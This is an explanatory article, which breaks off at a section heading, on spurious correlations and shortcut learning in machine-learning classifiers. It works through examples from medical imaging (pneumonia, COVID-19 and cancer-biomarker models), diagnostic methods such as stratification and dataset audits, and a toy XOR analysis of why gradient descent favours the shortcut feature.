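# Spurious Correlations and Pattern-Finding Without Structure in Machine Learning

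## Correlation, spurious correlation and learned structure

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. When some property of the examples is correlated with the right answer but the model should not rely on that correlation, the correlation is called spurious. It may be a coincidence or a by-product of how people collected the data, or it may be real and lasting but unacceptable as grounds for a decision. Models absorb such correlations easily because training keeps whatever helps to predict the answer. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists other names under which researchers have studied the problem, including shortcuts, dataset biases and simplicity bias.

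Sometimes, though, a model learns the rule that generated the data. This is hard to distinguish from learning a lucky association, because the two can produce identical results on the usual test.

### Fitting and testing a model

Suppose the task is to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Someone collects a few thousand pictures and attaches the right answer, the label, to each. The model is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, and it turns the pixels of a picture into a guess. Any property of the picture that the formula can use is a feature, or cue: a hump, a patch of green, the blur at the edge of a cheap lens. A loss function gives each guess a number for how wrong it is, and training looks for weights that make the average loss over the examples small. That average, the empirical risk, is

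R(w) = (1/n) × [loss(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + loss(yₙ, f(xₙ))],

where x₁ is the first picture, y₁ its label and f the model with weights w. The usual method is gradient descent: take a small batch of examples, work out which way each weight would have to move for the loss on that batch to fall, move every weight a short step that way, and repeat many thousands of times. Nothing in this procedure refers to cows. The loss compares a guess with a label, and as Ye and colleagues point out, it contains no term for the attribute of the picture that produced the guess.

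A model with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so developers keep part of the data out of training and score the finished model on it. They normally shuffle the whole collection before splitting it, so that this held-out test set resembles the training set in everything except the individual pictures. A good score on the test set is strong evidence against memorising, but it gives no evidence about which features the model uses to make its predictions.

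### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration of a spurious correlation, a thought experiment in which a network is trained to distinguish cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures are taken in green pastures and most of the camel pictures in deserts. The trained network fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach because it has been classifying pictures by the colour of the landscape.

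Suppose half the pictures in a dataset show cows and half show camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is right on 95% of the training pictures and about 95% of the test pictures, because the pictures were shuffled before being split into the two sets. A rule that uses the animal's shape and is wrong on 5% of pictures, whatever the background, also scores 95%. On new pictures where background and animal are unrelated, with half of each species on grass and half on sand, the shape rule still scores 95%, but the background rule drops to 50%, the same as random guessing.

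Splitting the original test set by animal and background would already have shown the difference. All the background rule's errors fall on the cows on sand and the camels on grass, and its accuracy on those pictures is zero. For this reason, researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. But computing it requires labels for the background as well as the animal, so someone must first suspect that the background matters.

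A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data the model is later applied to. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar test data, but not in the wider conditions its makers intended. The horse Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, used a shortcut. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading involuntary changes in his questioner's posture. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he couldn't.

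*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates the cow story with three real photographs labelled by a commercial service. The service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for a cow on an alpine pasture. For a cow at the seaside, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore but no animal, and for the third picture it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Three pictures are only an anecdote, but the paper also gives stronger evidence from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, so each location has a nearly constant background. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest named the wrong animal in 19.06% of pictures taken at those locations on other days, and in 41.04% of pictures from nine new locations in the same region. The mix of species was similar overall, so it probably does not explain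 the gap.

Scenery is not the whole explanation either. When Beery and colleagues cropped every picture down to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones, which is still more than double. Cropping does not remove differences in lighting, camera type and viewing angle, which also change with the location.

Later work finds the same kind of error in stronger models. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) examines mistakes on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, and counts a mistake as spurious when the wrong answer names something that often appears alongside what is actually in the picture. By that count, spurious correlations explain up to 15% of state-of-the-art models' errors on man-made objects. This criterion shows that an error fits the pattern, but not what happened inside the model. *Escaping the SpuriVerse*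 (2025) collects 124 spurious correlations for testing models that take both images and text. For example, a model may mistake a person walking with ski poles for a skier, or assume that a person standing near a lake is wet.

### Chance and confounding

Statisticians use "spurious" more narrowly, for a correlation that is not causal. Such a correlation arises either by chance or from a confounder, a third factor that influences both variables. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the moon as an example. Its phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two rise and fall together although neither causes the other. They add that this correlation is stable, and that a model might use moonlight to predict tides fairly well even though the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense.

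With many features and few examples, some features can appear to predict the label by chance. Suppose there are 50 labelled pictures and 1,000 features unrelated to animals, each set by a fair coin toss for every picture. A feature matches the label on 25 pictures on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The probability that it matches on 35 or more, or on 15 or fewer (in which case its opposite predicts just as well), is about 0.66%. Six or seven of the 1,000 features would therefore be expected to identify the animal with at least 70% accuracy, and about 33 with at least 66%. The best single feature will more likely than not reach 74%. On new pictures, the expected accuracy of each of these features is 50%.

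A model that combines features can find even stronger spurious correlations. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) reports simulations with 60 examples and either 800 or 6,400 unrelated variables. The largest correlation between one chosen variable and any other grew with the number of variables, and with 6,400, a combination of just a few could reproduce the chosen variable almost perfectly. Tyler Vigen's popular collection of absurd correlations includes one between the divorce rate in Maine and margarine consumption. *Big data in healthcare* cites the collection as a warning to medical researchers.

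Adding more examples weakens chance correlations. With 5,000 pictures instead of 50, the best of the 1,000 coin-toss features would reach only about 52% accuracy. More examples don't remove the correlation between cows and grass, because another million photographs from the same source will still show 95% of the cows on grass. Adding more variables to compare produces more chance correlations. *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* proves that very large databases must contain arbitrary correlations that arise from size alone, but the theorem doesn't establish how often a trained model will learn one of them.

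### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Machine-learning papers use the word "spurious" more loosely than statisticians do. Bell and Wang searched the literature for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut" and found 713 papers. They drew 200 at random, discarded the irrelevant and poor ones, which left 49, and added 16 that the others often cited. They sorted the reasons researchers gave in these 65 papers for objecting to a correlation into four "pragmatic frames": relevance, generalizability, human-likeness and harmfulness. One case can fall under all four. If a model detects pneumonia from a metal token that technicians place in the X-ray's field of view, one could object that the token is irrelevant to the disease, that it will not predict pneumonia elsewhere, that no physician would use it, or that patients may be harmed.

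Each of these reasons depends on a decision that the data do not contain. Relevance depends on the task. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of a person holding up a tench, a kind of fish. Only the fish counts as relevant, because the permitted labels include "tench" but not "angler" or "person". Researchers who appeal to generalizability have to name the data to which the correlation should generalize, and they seldom do. It can't be all possible data, because any correlation fails in some conceivable world, so every correlation would be spurious. Human-likeness assumes a settled account of how people see, but findings on visual perception differ between societies. It is also an odd standard for projects whose stated aim is to outperform people. As for harmfulness, most nurses in the world are women and most chief executives of large American companies are men. An image generator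 that depicts them this way reproduces a stable fact, but people may still reasonably object to it.

That last case differs in kind from the cows, so it helps to have a separate term for each. A correlation is empirically spurious when it arose by chance or from a third factor and fails once conditions change. It is normatively spurious when people have moral, legal or task-related reasons not to use it, even though it may well hold and be predictive. Bell and Wang do not use these labels, but their frames divide in roughly this way. Generalizability is on the empirical side and harmfulness on the normative side, while relevance and human-likeness can be on either.

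Better evidence about future conditions can show that a correlation, such as the one between moonlight and tides, is not empirically spurious, but predictive success does not resolve a normative objection, however great it is. Some correlations are open to both empirical and normative objections. Bell and Wang note that online abuse mentions minority groups disproportionately often, so the mention of a group is a stable cue for abuse. A filter that relies on this cue will block harmless posts by and about those groups, which is both an injustice and an error.

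### Core and spurious parts of the input

For the empirical kind there is a formal definition. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, split the input x into two parts, c and s, such that

P_train(c | y) = P_test(c | y), while P_train(s | y) ≠ P_test(s | y).

Given the right answer y, the core features c have the same distribution in training and in later use, but the spurious features s do not. Cows have the same shapes in both settings, but grass appears behind 95% of them in training and 50% in later use, so grass belongs to s.

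*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) uses information to distinguish the core part of an input from the spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the answer beyond what the core part provides during training, but not in use. Taken literally, this definition excludes a network that recognises cows by their green backgrounds. If an animal's shape completely determines what it is, the background adds no information even in training, yet a network may rely on it because green is easier to detect than a cow. The definition fits better if "core" means the shape as far as the model can detect it.

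Their experiment is also valuable because it is a rare case in which the core features are known with certainty. The task is to predict which of two search algorithms will do better on a numerical problem. Both algorithms use only which of two candidate solutions is better, not how much better, so stretching the scale of values unevenly without changing their order does not affect the result. A model with access to all the standard descriptions of a problem scored an R² of 0.85 on the original test problems (R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average), but only 0.23 on stretched versions with the same correct answers. A model restricted to descriptions that stretching cannot affect scored 0.45 on both. Testing only on the original problems would therefore have favored the model that relied on irrelevant information.

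### Why the data cannot settle it alone

A statistical test that could sort features into core and spurious would be useful. Gardner and colleagues (2021) suggested a basis for one, proposing that in language tasks every simple correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, since context can always reverse what a word contributes. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) tests the idea on a toy model of restaurant reviews. Each review has a subject, a verb phrase and an adjective ("the pizza", "was not", "too greasy"), and the label is whether the writer was pleased.

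Suppose 45% of reviews praise pizza, 45% criticise sushi, 5% praise sushi and 5% criticise pizza. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review with 90% accuracy. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any review leaves its label unchanged, so this is a spurious correlation in the classical sense. "Delicious" also correlates with praise, but because it expresses the praise. The food word, the verb and the adjective would all be uncorrelated with the label only if pizza and sushi received equal shares of praise and writers negated their verbs exactly half the time in both positive and negative reviews. No real body of text meets these conditions, and every further rule of grammar adds more of them.

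So almost every feature correlates with the label, including the legitimate ones, and a correlation doesn't show that a feature is bad. A lack of correlation doesn't show whether a feature is legitimate either, because in the perfectly balanced case neither "not" nor "delicious" predicts the label on its own, yet changing either word can flip it. Distinguishing "pizza" from "delicious" requires knowing how changing each word would affect the label, and Eisenstein concludes that this domain knowledge has to come from outside the statistics.

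Arjovsky and colleagues offer a partial solution. If 80% of the cows in one collection of photographs are on pasture, and 90% in a collection from another country, the difference shows that the background is an unstable cue. Shuffling the two collections together, as is normal practice, discards this evidence. They also give a numerical example in which a quantity A produces Y with some random noise, and Y produces B with noise of variance 1. The best prediction of Y from both A and B gives B a weight of 10/11 when the first noise has variance 10, and 20/21 when it has variance 20. Only the rule that uses A alone keeps the same coefficient in both settings, and only that rule still works if somebody changes B directly. B is correlated with Y because it is an effect of Y, not because of chance or confounding, but it is still the wrong basis for the prediction.

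This helps but does not refute Eisenstein, because somebody must have kept the sources apart and chosen ones that differ in the relevant respect. Two collections that each show 95% of their cows on grass would not reveal that the link between cows and grass is spurious. Training a model to use the difference between sources is also difficult. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the cows and camels into a synthetic problem in which the animal's signal is a hundred times weaker than the background's, and warns that methods which check stability through the training error may accept solutions that use the background.

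### What counts as grasping structure

Ideally, a model learns structure instead of spurious correlations. But "structure" is a vague word, and claims that a model has learned it range from modest to very strong. Three increasingly strict criteria make such claims testable.

The least demanding requirement is that the rule should hold when irrelevant conditions change. A cow detector that works on the beach meets it. The predictor with an R² of 0.45 on both the plain and the stretched problems also meets it, even though it predicts rather poorly.

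A more demanding requirement is that the rule extend to new combinations of familiar parts. Eisenstein remarks that a system that depends on negation being rare cannot count as competent in the language, however well it scores where negation is rare. A reader who knows "delicious" and "the furthest possible thing from" understands "the furthest possible thing from delicious" at first sight. A model that has only counted which words go with praise will get a review containing that phrase wrong. It may make the same mistake for every restaurant in every city, in which case testing it in different places would never expose the fault.

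The strongest requirement is that what the model learned can be reused to answer a different question. Arjovsky and colleagues cite Newton, noting that if the apple and the planets obey the same equations, there is good reason to believe in gravitation. A formula that only forecasts where a planet will be next month, however exact, cannot be applied to apples. Researchers use the term "world model" for an internal representation of the states and rules behind the data that can be used to answer new questions. Accuracy on the original question, even on entirely new examples, cannot show that a network has a world model, so the network has to be tested on a different question.

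## Medical image classifiers that rely on the wrong signs

Healthy lungs look dark on a chest X-ray because they are full of air, and pneumonia shows up as pale patches. Hospitals keep large archives of these X-rays with radiologists' written reports, which can supply the labels for machine learning. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well a neural network trained to detect pneumonia works at hospitals that contributed none of its training data.

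They used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the NIH Clinical Center (a government research hospital), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. They copied the design of CheXNet, a published pneumonia detector, and trained one model on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays, and one on both. They tested all three on X-rays of patients who were not in the training data.

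Their measure was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
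| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network did worse at the other hospital than at the one where it was trained. Neither did significantly worse on X-rays from Indiana, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

The network trained on both hospitals (bottom row) scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, far better than anything else in the table. But it scored 0.733 on the NIH part of that set and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part, about the same as the networks trained at a single hospital. So it was hardly any better than they were at picking out the sick patients within either hospital.

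### How "which hospital" becomes a predictor

This is because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. Zech and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. First, most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Second, the program that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive even when the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Some of the gap may therefore come from the labelling rather than the patients.

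A rule could ignore the lungs and give every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score and every NIH X-ray a low one. At these rates, about 92% of the pooled X-rays with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it come from NIH. If we draw one X-ray of each kind, the probability that the one with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH is about 0.92 × 0.80, or 0.73, and the rule ranks those pairs correctly. In about 25% of draws, both X-rays come from the same hospital and get the same score, so ranking them is a guess that is right half the time. The rule's AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.125, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they ran this rule on the real test set.

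Knowing which hospital a patient came from helps a great deal when comparing patients from different hospitals, but not at all when comparing patients from the same one.

The relevant number for a doctor at Mount Sinai is 0.805, because she already knows where she works and wants to know which of her patients have pneumonia. One could defend the network on the grounds that a good doctor also considers how common a disease is among her patients, but that doesn't help her tell those patients apart.

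X-rays contain enough information for a network to identify the hospital they came from and use it as a cue. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays. Heat maps of the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's output highlighted the metal token in the corner that marks the patient's left or right side, and hospitals use different tokens. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also reveal the hospital. When the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions per NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect that this is due to subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

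The best evidence that the pneumonia detector recognises the hospital comes from another experiment, since showing that a network can do so doesn't prove that the detector does. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a 5% rate, the network scored 0.739 on pooled test data and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on the pooled data and 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance had a similar effect (0.849 and 0.683). The images came from the same two archives throughout, so the obvious explanation is that the network used the hospital more when the hospital was more informative. The Indiana estimates have wide, overlapping margins of error, so I put more weight on the growing gap between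 the pooled and Indiana scores than on the exact size of the drop in Indiana.

Pooling did not obviously harm the network in the natural data. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than either single-hospital network, but its score on the pooled test set was misleading. Zech and colleagues set the threshold on each test set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. At those thresholds, the jointly trained network raised false alarms on 29% of the pneumonia-free X-rays in the pooled test set and 77% of those in Indiana.

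A model trained and used at a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network correctly identified whether portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

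Developers who know about a misleading cue can sometimes train a network not to use it. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, did this for the direction of the X-ray beam, front to back or back to front. They used adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict the unwanted cue from the first network's output, and training penalizes the first network when the second succeeds. The resulting pneumonia detector did better at outside hospitals than a standard one.

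### COVID-19 detectors

That remedy needs data that include both sick and healthy patients for each value of the cue. Early in the pandemic, many developers of COVID-19 detectors had no such data, because they took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. Any systematic difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. Training a network to ignore the source would also have penalised it for detecting the disease.

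DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a detector of this kind. Their positives were 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers, and their negatives came from the NIH archive of 112,120 X-rays. The network did well on held-out X-rays from these sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. They then trained a network on the Valencia data, in which the positives and negatives came from the same region and had been published by the same research team. They expected fewer shortcuts, but this network also did well on held-out X-rays from its own dataset and poorly on those from the other dataset.

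DeGrave and colleagues checked several other possible causes of the drop. Simpler models had the same gap, so the network's size did not explain it. "Positive" might also have meant different things in the two datasets. X-rays printed in scientific papers probably show clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a normal X-ray. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

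They next looked for the cues themselves, starting with a kind of heat map called Expected Gradients. It compares an X-ray x with many reference X-rays x′ and blends each reference gradually into x. The importance of pixel i is the average of

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ,

where f is the network's output and the derivative, taken at a random point along the blend, measures how strongly the output responds to that pixel. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19.

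The researchers also trained a pair of image generators to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and back. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they often also added or removed markers and altered the borders. A network could therefore learn from the real signs, but also from many false ones.

In the most direct check, DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the negative one's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the positive one's fell by 5.63. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive X-rays, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

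They infer that only a minority of the network's performance came from genuine signs of disease, but they did not measure that share. Half the performance disappeared at new hospitals. They showed that some of the remaining half could come from cues that also work at the new hospitals, such as the patient's position, but they did not show how much.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models. The paper names shortcut learning as a major reason.

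### Diet from knee X-rays

In these two cases the disease leaves real signs in the image, so it is hard to tell how much of a score comes from shortcuts. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling avoided this problem in a 2024 paper by choosing traits that should not be detectable in a knee X-ray. They trained ResNet18, a fairly small standard network, to predict which patients avoid refried beans and which avoid beer. Medical Independent (2025) reports AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

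The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease. According to Healthcare in Europe, the researchers found that a network could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. They attribute the diet results to confounders such as differences in X-ray equipment. If participants at one clinic drink less beer and that clinic has its own X-ray machine, a network can predict beer drinking from signs of which machine took the image. ZME Science reports that extensive preprocessing and normalisation of the images did not remove the patterns.

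Some of the signal may still come from the knee. Men tend to have larger knees than women, so if the men in the study drank more beer, bone size would help predict beer drinking. That correlation would come from anatomy rather than equipment, but it still wouldn't be evidence that beer changes the knee. Either way, the model reached an AUC of 0.73 on a question with no sensible answer, so a similar AUC on a reasonable-sounding question should be treated with caution. The result doesn't show that any particular model of knee disease uses the same cues.

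### Predicting one tumour marker by detecting another

Cancer pathology has a subtler version of the problem, in which the misleading cue is part of the disease rather than something unrelated to it, like a token or a scanner.

Some cancer drugs work only on tumours with a particular mutation or other molecular feature, called a biomarker. Testing for biomarkers takes time and money, but pathologists already examine a stained slice of nearly every tumour. Several groups have therefore trained networks to predict biomarkers from images of these slices. Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues examined such models in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) reports that they used data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer.

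One of their examples is BRAF, a gene that is mutated in some cancers. In colorectal cancer, BRAF mutations often occur with microsatellite instability (MSI), in which cells fail to repair certain copying errors in their DNA. Tumours with MSI often look distinctive under the microscope, for instance because they contain many immune cells. A network trained to predict BRAF mutations receives only the slides and the BRAF labels. Detecting the MSI pattern lowers its loss, because tumours with that pattern often have the mutation. The held-out test patients have the same mixture of markers, so the network scores well on them too, even if it has learned nothing about what a BRAF mutation does to tissue.

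In an invented example, half of 200 patients have MSI. The network flags 90% of the tumours with MSI and 10% of those without it, regardless of BRAF status.

| Patients | Flagged among those with a BRAF mutation | Flagged among those without one |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 73 of 90 (81%) | 27 of 110 (25%) |
| 100 with MSI | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| 100 without MSI | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |

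Over all the patients, the network seems to detect BRAF mutations quite well, with an AUC of about 0.78. But the association disappears when the patients are stratified, or divided, by MSI status. Within each group, the network flags patients with and without the mutation at the same rate, and the AUC is 0.5. This harms patients whose markers don't follow the usual pattern. The network misses nine of the ten people who have a BRAF mutation without MSI.

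Plain accuracy would not have shown this. The network predicts mutation status correctly for 78% of all patients, 74% of those with MSI and 82% of those without. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies in the two groups, so it can't be higher than both. Stratification needs a measure like the AUC, which compares patients with and without the mutation inside each group.

Real models are less extreme than this one. The Pathologist reports that performance often dropped substantially within subgroups, such as when researchers predicted MSI among colorectal cancer patients who were alike in other linked markers. It also dropped when they grouped patients by total mutations or by tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks.

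Grade also provides a useful baseline. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that, for certain tasks, the networks scored just over 80%, while grade alone scored about 75%. The networks therefore gained about five points over a number already in the patient's file. In the pneumonia study, the network's 0.931 should likewise be compared with the hospital-only rule's 0.861 rather than with 0.5, the score expected from guessing. A strong baseline does not prove that the network uses grade, since two predictors can reach similar scores in different ways, but it limits how much we can infer from the score about anything beyond grade.

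MSI and BRAF mutations occur together for biological reasons, and probably do so at most hospitals, so their link is not spurious in the way that the metal token's link to pneumonia is. Replacing the token would immediately break that link. The link between MSI and BRAF may be good enough for deciding which patients to test first, and the Warwick researchers accept that such models can help with triage and with screening candidates for drug development. But it is a poor basis for choosing one patient's treatment, which depends on whether that patient has the mutation. The researchers therefore argue against using the models in place of molecular tests.

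Zech and colleagues describe a similar case in X-rays of a collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. Such a network could work well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### What each test can miss

Testing at an outside hospital exposed the flaw in the pneumonia and COVID-19 detectors, but such a test works only if the misleading cue changes between hospitals. The chest-tube cue doesn't change, and the link between MSI and BRAF may not either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a detector that relied on either might pass an external test.

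The outside hospital used to test a model may also be less independent than it sounds. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review, found five studies that claimed external validation after testing on a held-out site of the Osteoarthritis Initiative, where every site follows the same protocol. A score can also fall when the hospital stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report a COVID-19 model whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. A lower score on an external test shows that something has changed, but identifying the change takes further work.

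Heat maps can help with that, as they did with the metal token, but they show where a network is responding, not what it is responding to. If a lung is highlighted, the network could be responding to pneumonia or to the grain of a particular scanner, which is present throughout the image. A cue spread across most of the picture, like the one that identified NIH X-rays, leaves no suspicious spot to notice. Heat maps can also be produced for tasks that make no sense. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) points out that the refried-bean predictions came with saliency maps too.

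Editing the image gives firmer evidence because researchers can change one thing and measure the effect. *RoentMod* (2026) automates this for chest X-rays by adding signs of one disease to a normal X-ray and recording how a model's predictions for other diseases change. In existing models those predictions often rose as well, which resembles the confusion between MSI and BRAF. The method depends on the edit adding signs of only one disease, and an image generator trained on real X-rays might also add signs of a second.

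Stratification can expose a cue that holds in every hospital, but like worst-group accuracy, it requires someone to suspect the third factor and measure it. Each added factor also makes the groups smaller. In the invented example, only ten patients have a BRAF mutation without MSI, so flagging one more or one fewer changes the rate by ten percentage points. If a mutation makes a tumour look more abnormal, a higher grade is one of the mutation's real effects, and comparing only tumours of the same grade removes part of the signal the network was supposed to find. A drop in performance then shows that the network adds little information beyond the grade, but not that it has picked up something unrelated to the mutation.

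Researchers can also check a dataset for likely shortcuts before training a classifier on it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit called G-AUDIT, which scores every recorded attribute of a dataset on utility and detectability. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability measures how well a model can infer the attribute from the image. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both.

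The pneumonia data show how this works. A standard measure of what an attribute A reveals about a label Y is their mutual information,

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. For the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, H(Y) is about 0.48 bits, and knowing the hospital reduces it to about 0.32. The hospital therefore removes about a third of the uncertainty about pneumonia, and a network can detect it almost perfectly. In the balanced set, with 5% pneumonia at each hospital, the hospital is just as detectable but its mutual information with the label is zero.

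Drenkow and colleagues applied their audit to 25,331 photographs of malignant and benign skin lesions. The attributes with the highest combined scores were the year of the picture and its original height and width, all with detectability above 0.86. Age had a utility of 0.035, not far below the 0.052 for the year, but a detectability of only 0.112. Height and width can indicate which camera or clinic produced a picture, and the networks could still infer them after the researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions. By inserting an artificial cue of matching strength, the researchers estimated that relying on one of these attributes could lower a model's AUC by up to about 0.2. This is a worst-case estimate, and it doesn't show that any existing skin-cancer model relies on these attributes.

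Drenkow and colleagues say their audit would have found cues such as watermarks and chest drains automatically, but an audit can find a cue only if the dataset has a column for it or for something closely linked to it. Nobody had flagged the inverted colours at Mount Sinai until the researchers looked at the images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* instead builds detectors for particular image properties, which need no such column. Sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a widely available set of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three sets that medical professionals had curated. Such negative results do not rule out differences in markers or shoulder position.

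An audit also cannot show whether a cue is legitimate, because, as Eisenstein argued, judging that takes knowledge from outside the data. For example, MSI would probably score high on both utility and detectability in a set of colorectal slides with BRAF labels, just as the hospital does in the pneumonia data.

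## Why training favours the easier of two cues

Nobody knows how accurately a network could detect pneumonia from the lungs alone. The X-ray studies therefore can't show whether the networks used hospital markers because the real signs were too faint or because the markers were easier to learn. Researchers can separate these explanations with artificial data, which they design so that they know exactly how well each cue predicts the answer.

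In a simple version of the problem, each example is a list of numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label y is the product of the first two, x₁x₂, so it is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. Apart from a change of sign, this is the XOR ("exclusive or") function. The third number, x₃, equals the label in 95% of examples. The remaining numbers are coin tosses. The product is the core feature and x₃ is the spurious one. Answering with x₃ gives 95% accuracy, and multiplying the first two numbers gives 100%.

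Even a tiny network can do the multiplication, since

x₁x₂ = ½(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|),

and two ReLU units can compute each absolute value. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise.) If a network answers with x₃ anyway, the cause is the training and not a lack of capacity.

### The first steps of training

The network turns each example into a score f, and its answer is the sign of f. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)), is small when the score has the right sign and is far from zero. At each step of gradient descent, the slope of the loss pushes every weight up or down, and a chosen number, the learning rate, scales how far the weight moves. For a weight that multiplies the input xᵢ directly, the size and direction of this push is the average of

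r × y × xᵢ, where r = 1/(1 + e^(yf)).

The error signal r is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer. At the start of training, all scores are close to zero, so r is about 0.5 for every example.

The average of y × x₃ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the weight on x₃ gets a push of 0.45. The product y × x₁ = x₁²x₂ = x₂ averages zero, as does y × x₂, so neither input predicts y on its own. The first step therefore raises the weight on x₃ and leaves the weights on x₁ and x₂ unchanged, apart from random fluctuations.

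A network can learn the product only through hidden units that combine both inputs. Random starting weights make some units respond slightly more to x₁ + x₂ than to x₁ − x₂, and training can enlarge that difference, but it starts out tiny. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyze this for a network with one layer of ReLU units. Early in training, the weights for both cues grow geometrically, but each step also adds a fixed amount. With d inputs, that amount is roughly √d times larger for x₃ than for the product. This gives x₃ a large head start, though at this stage it doesn't slow the learning of the product.

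### How the shortcut slows the core feature
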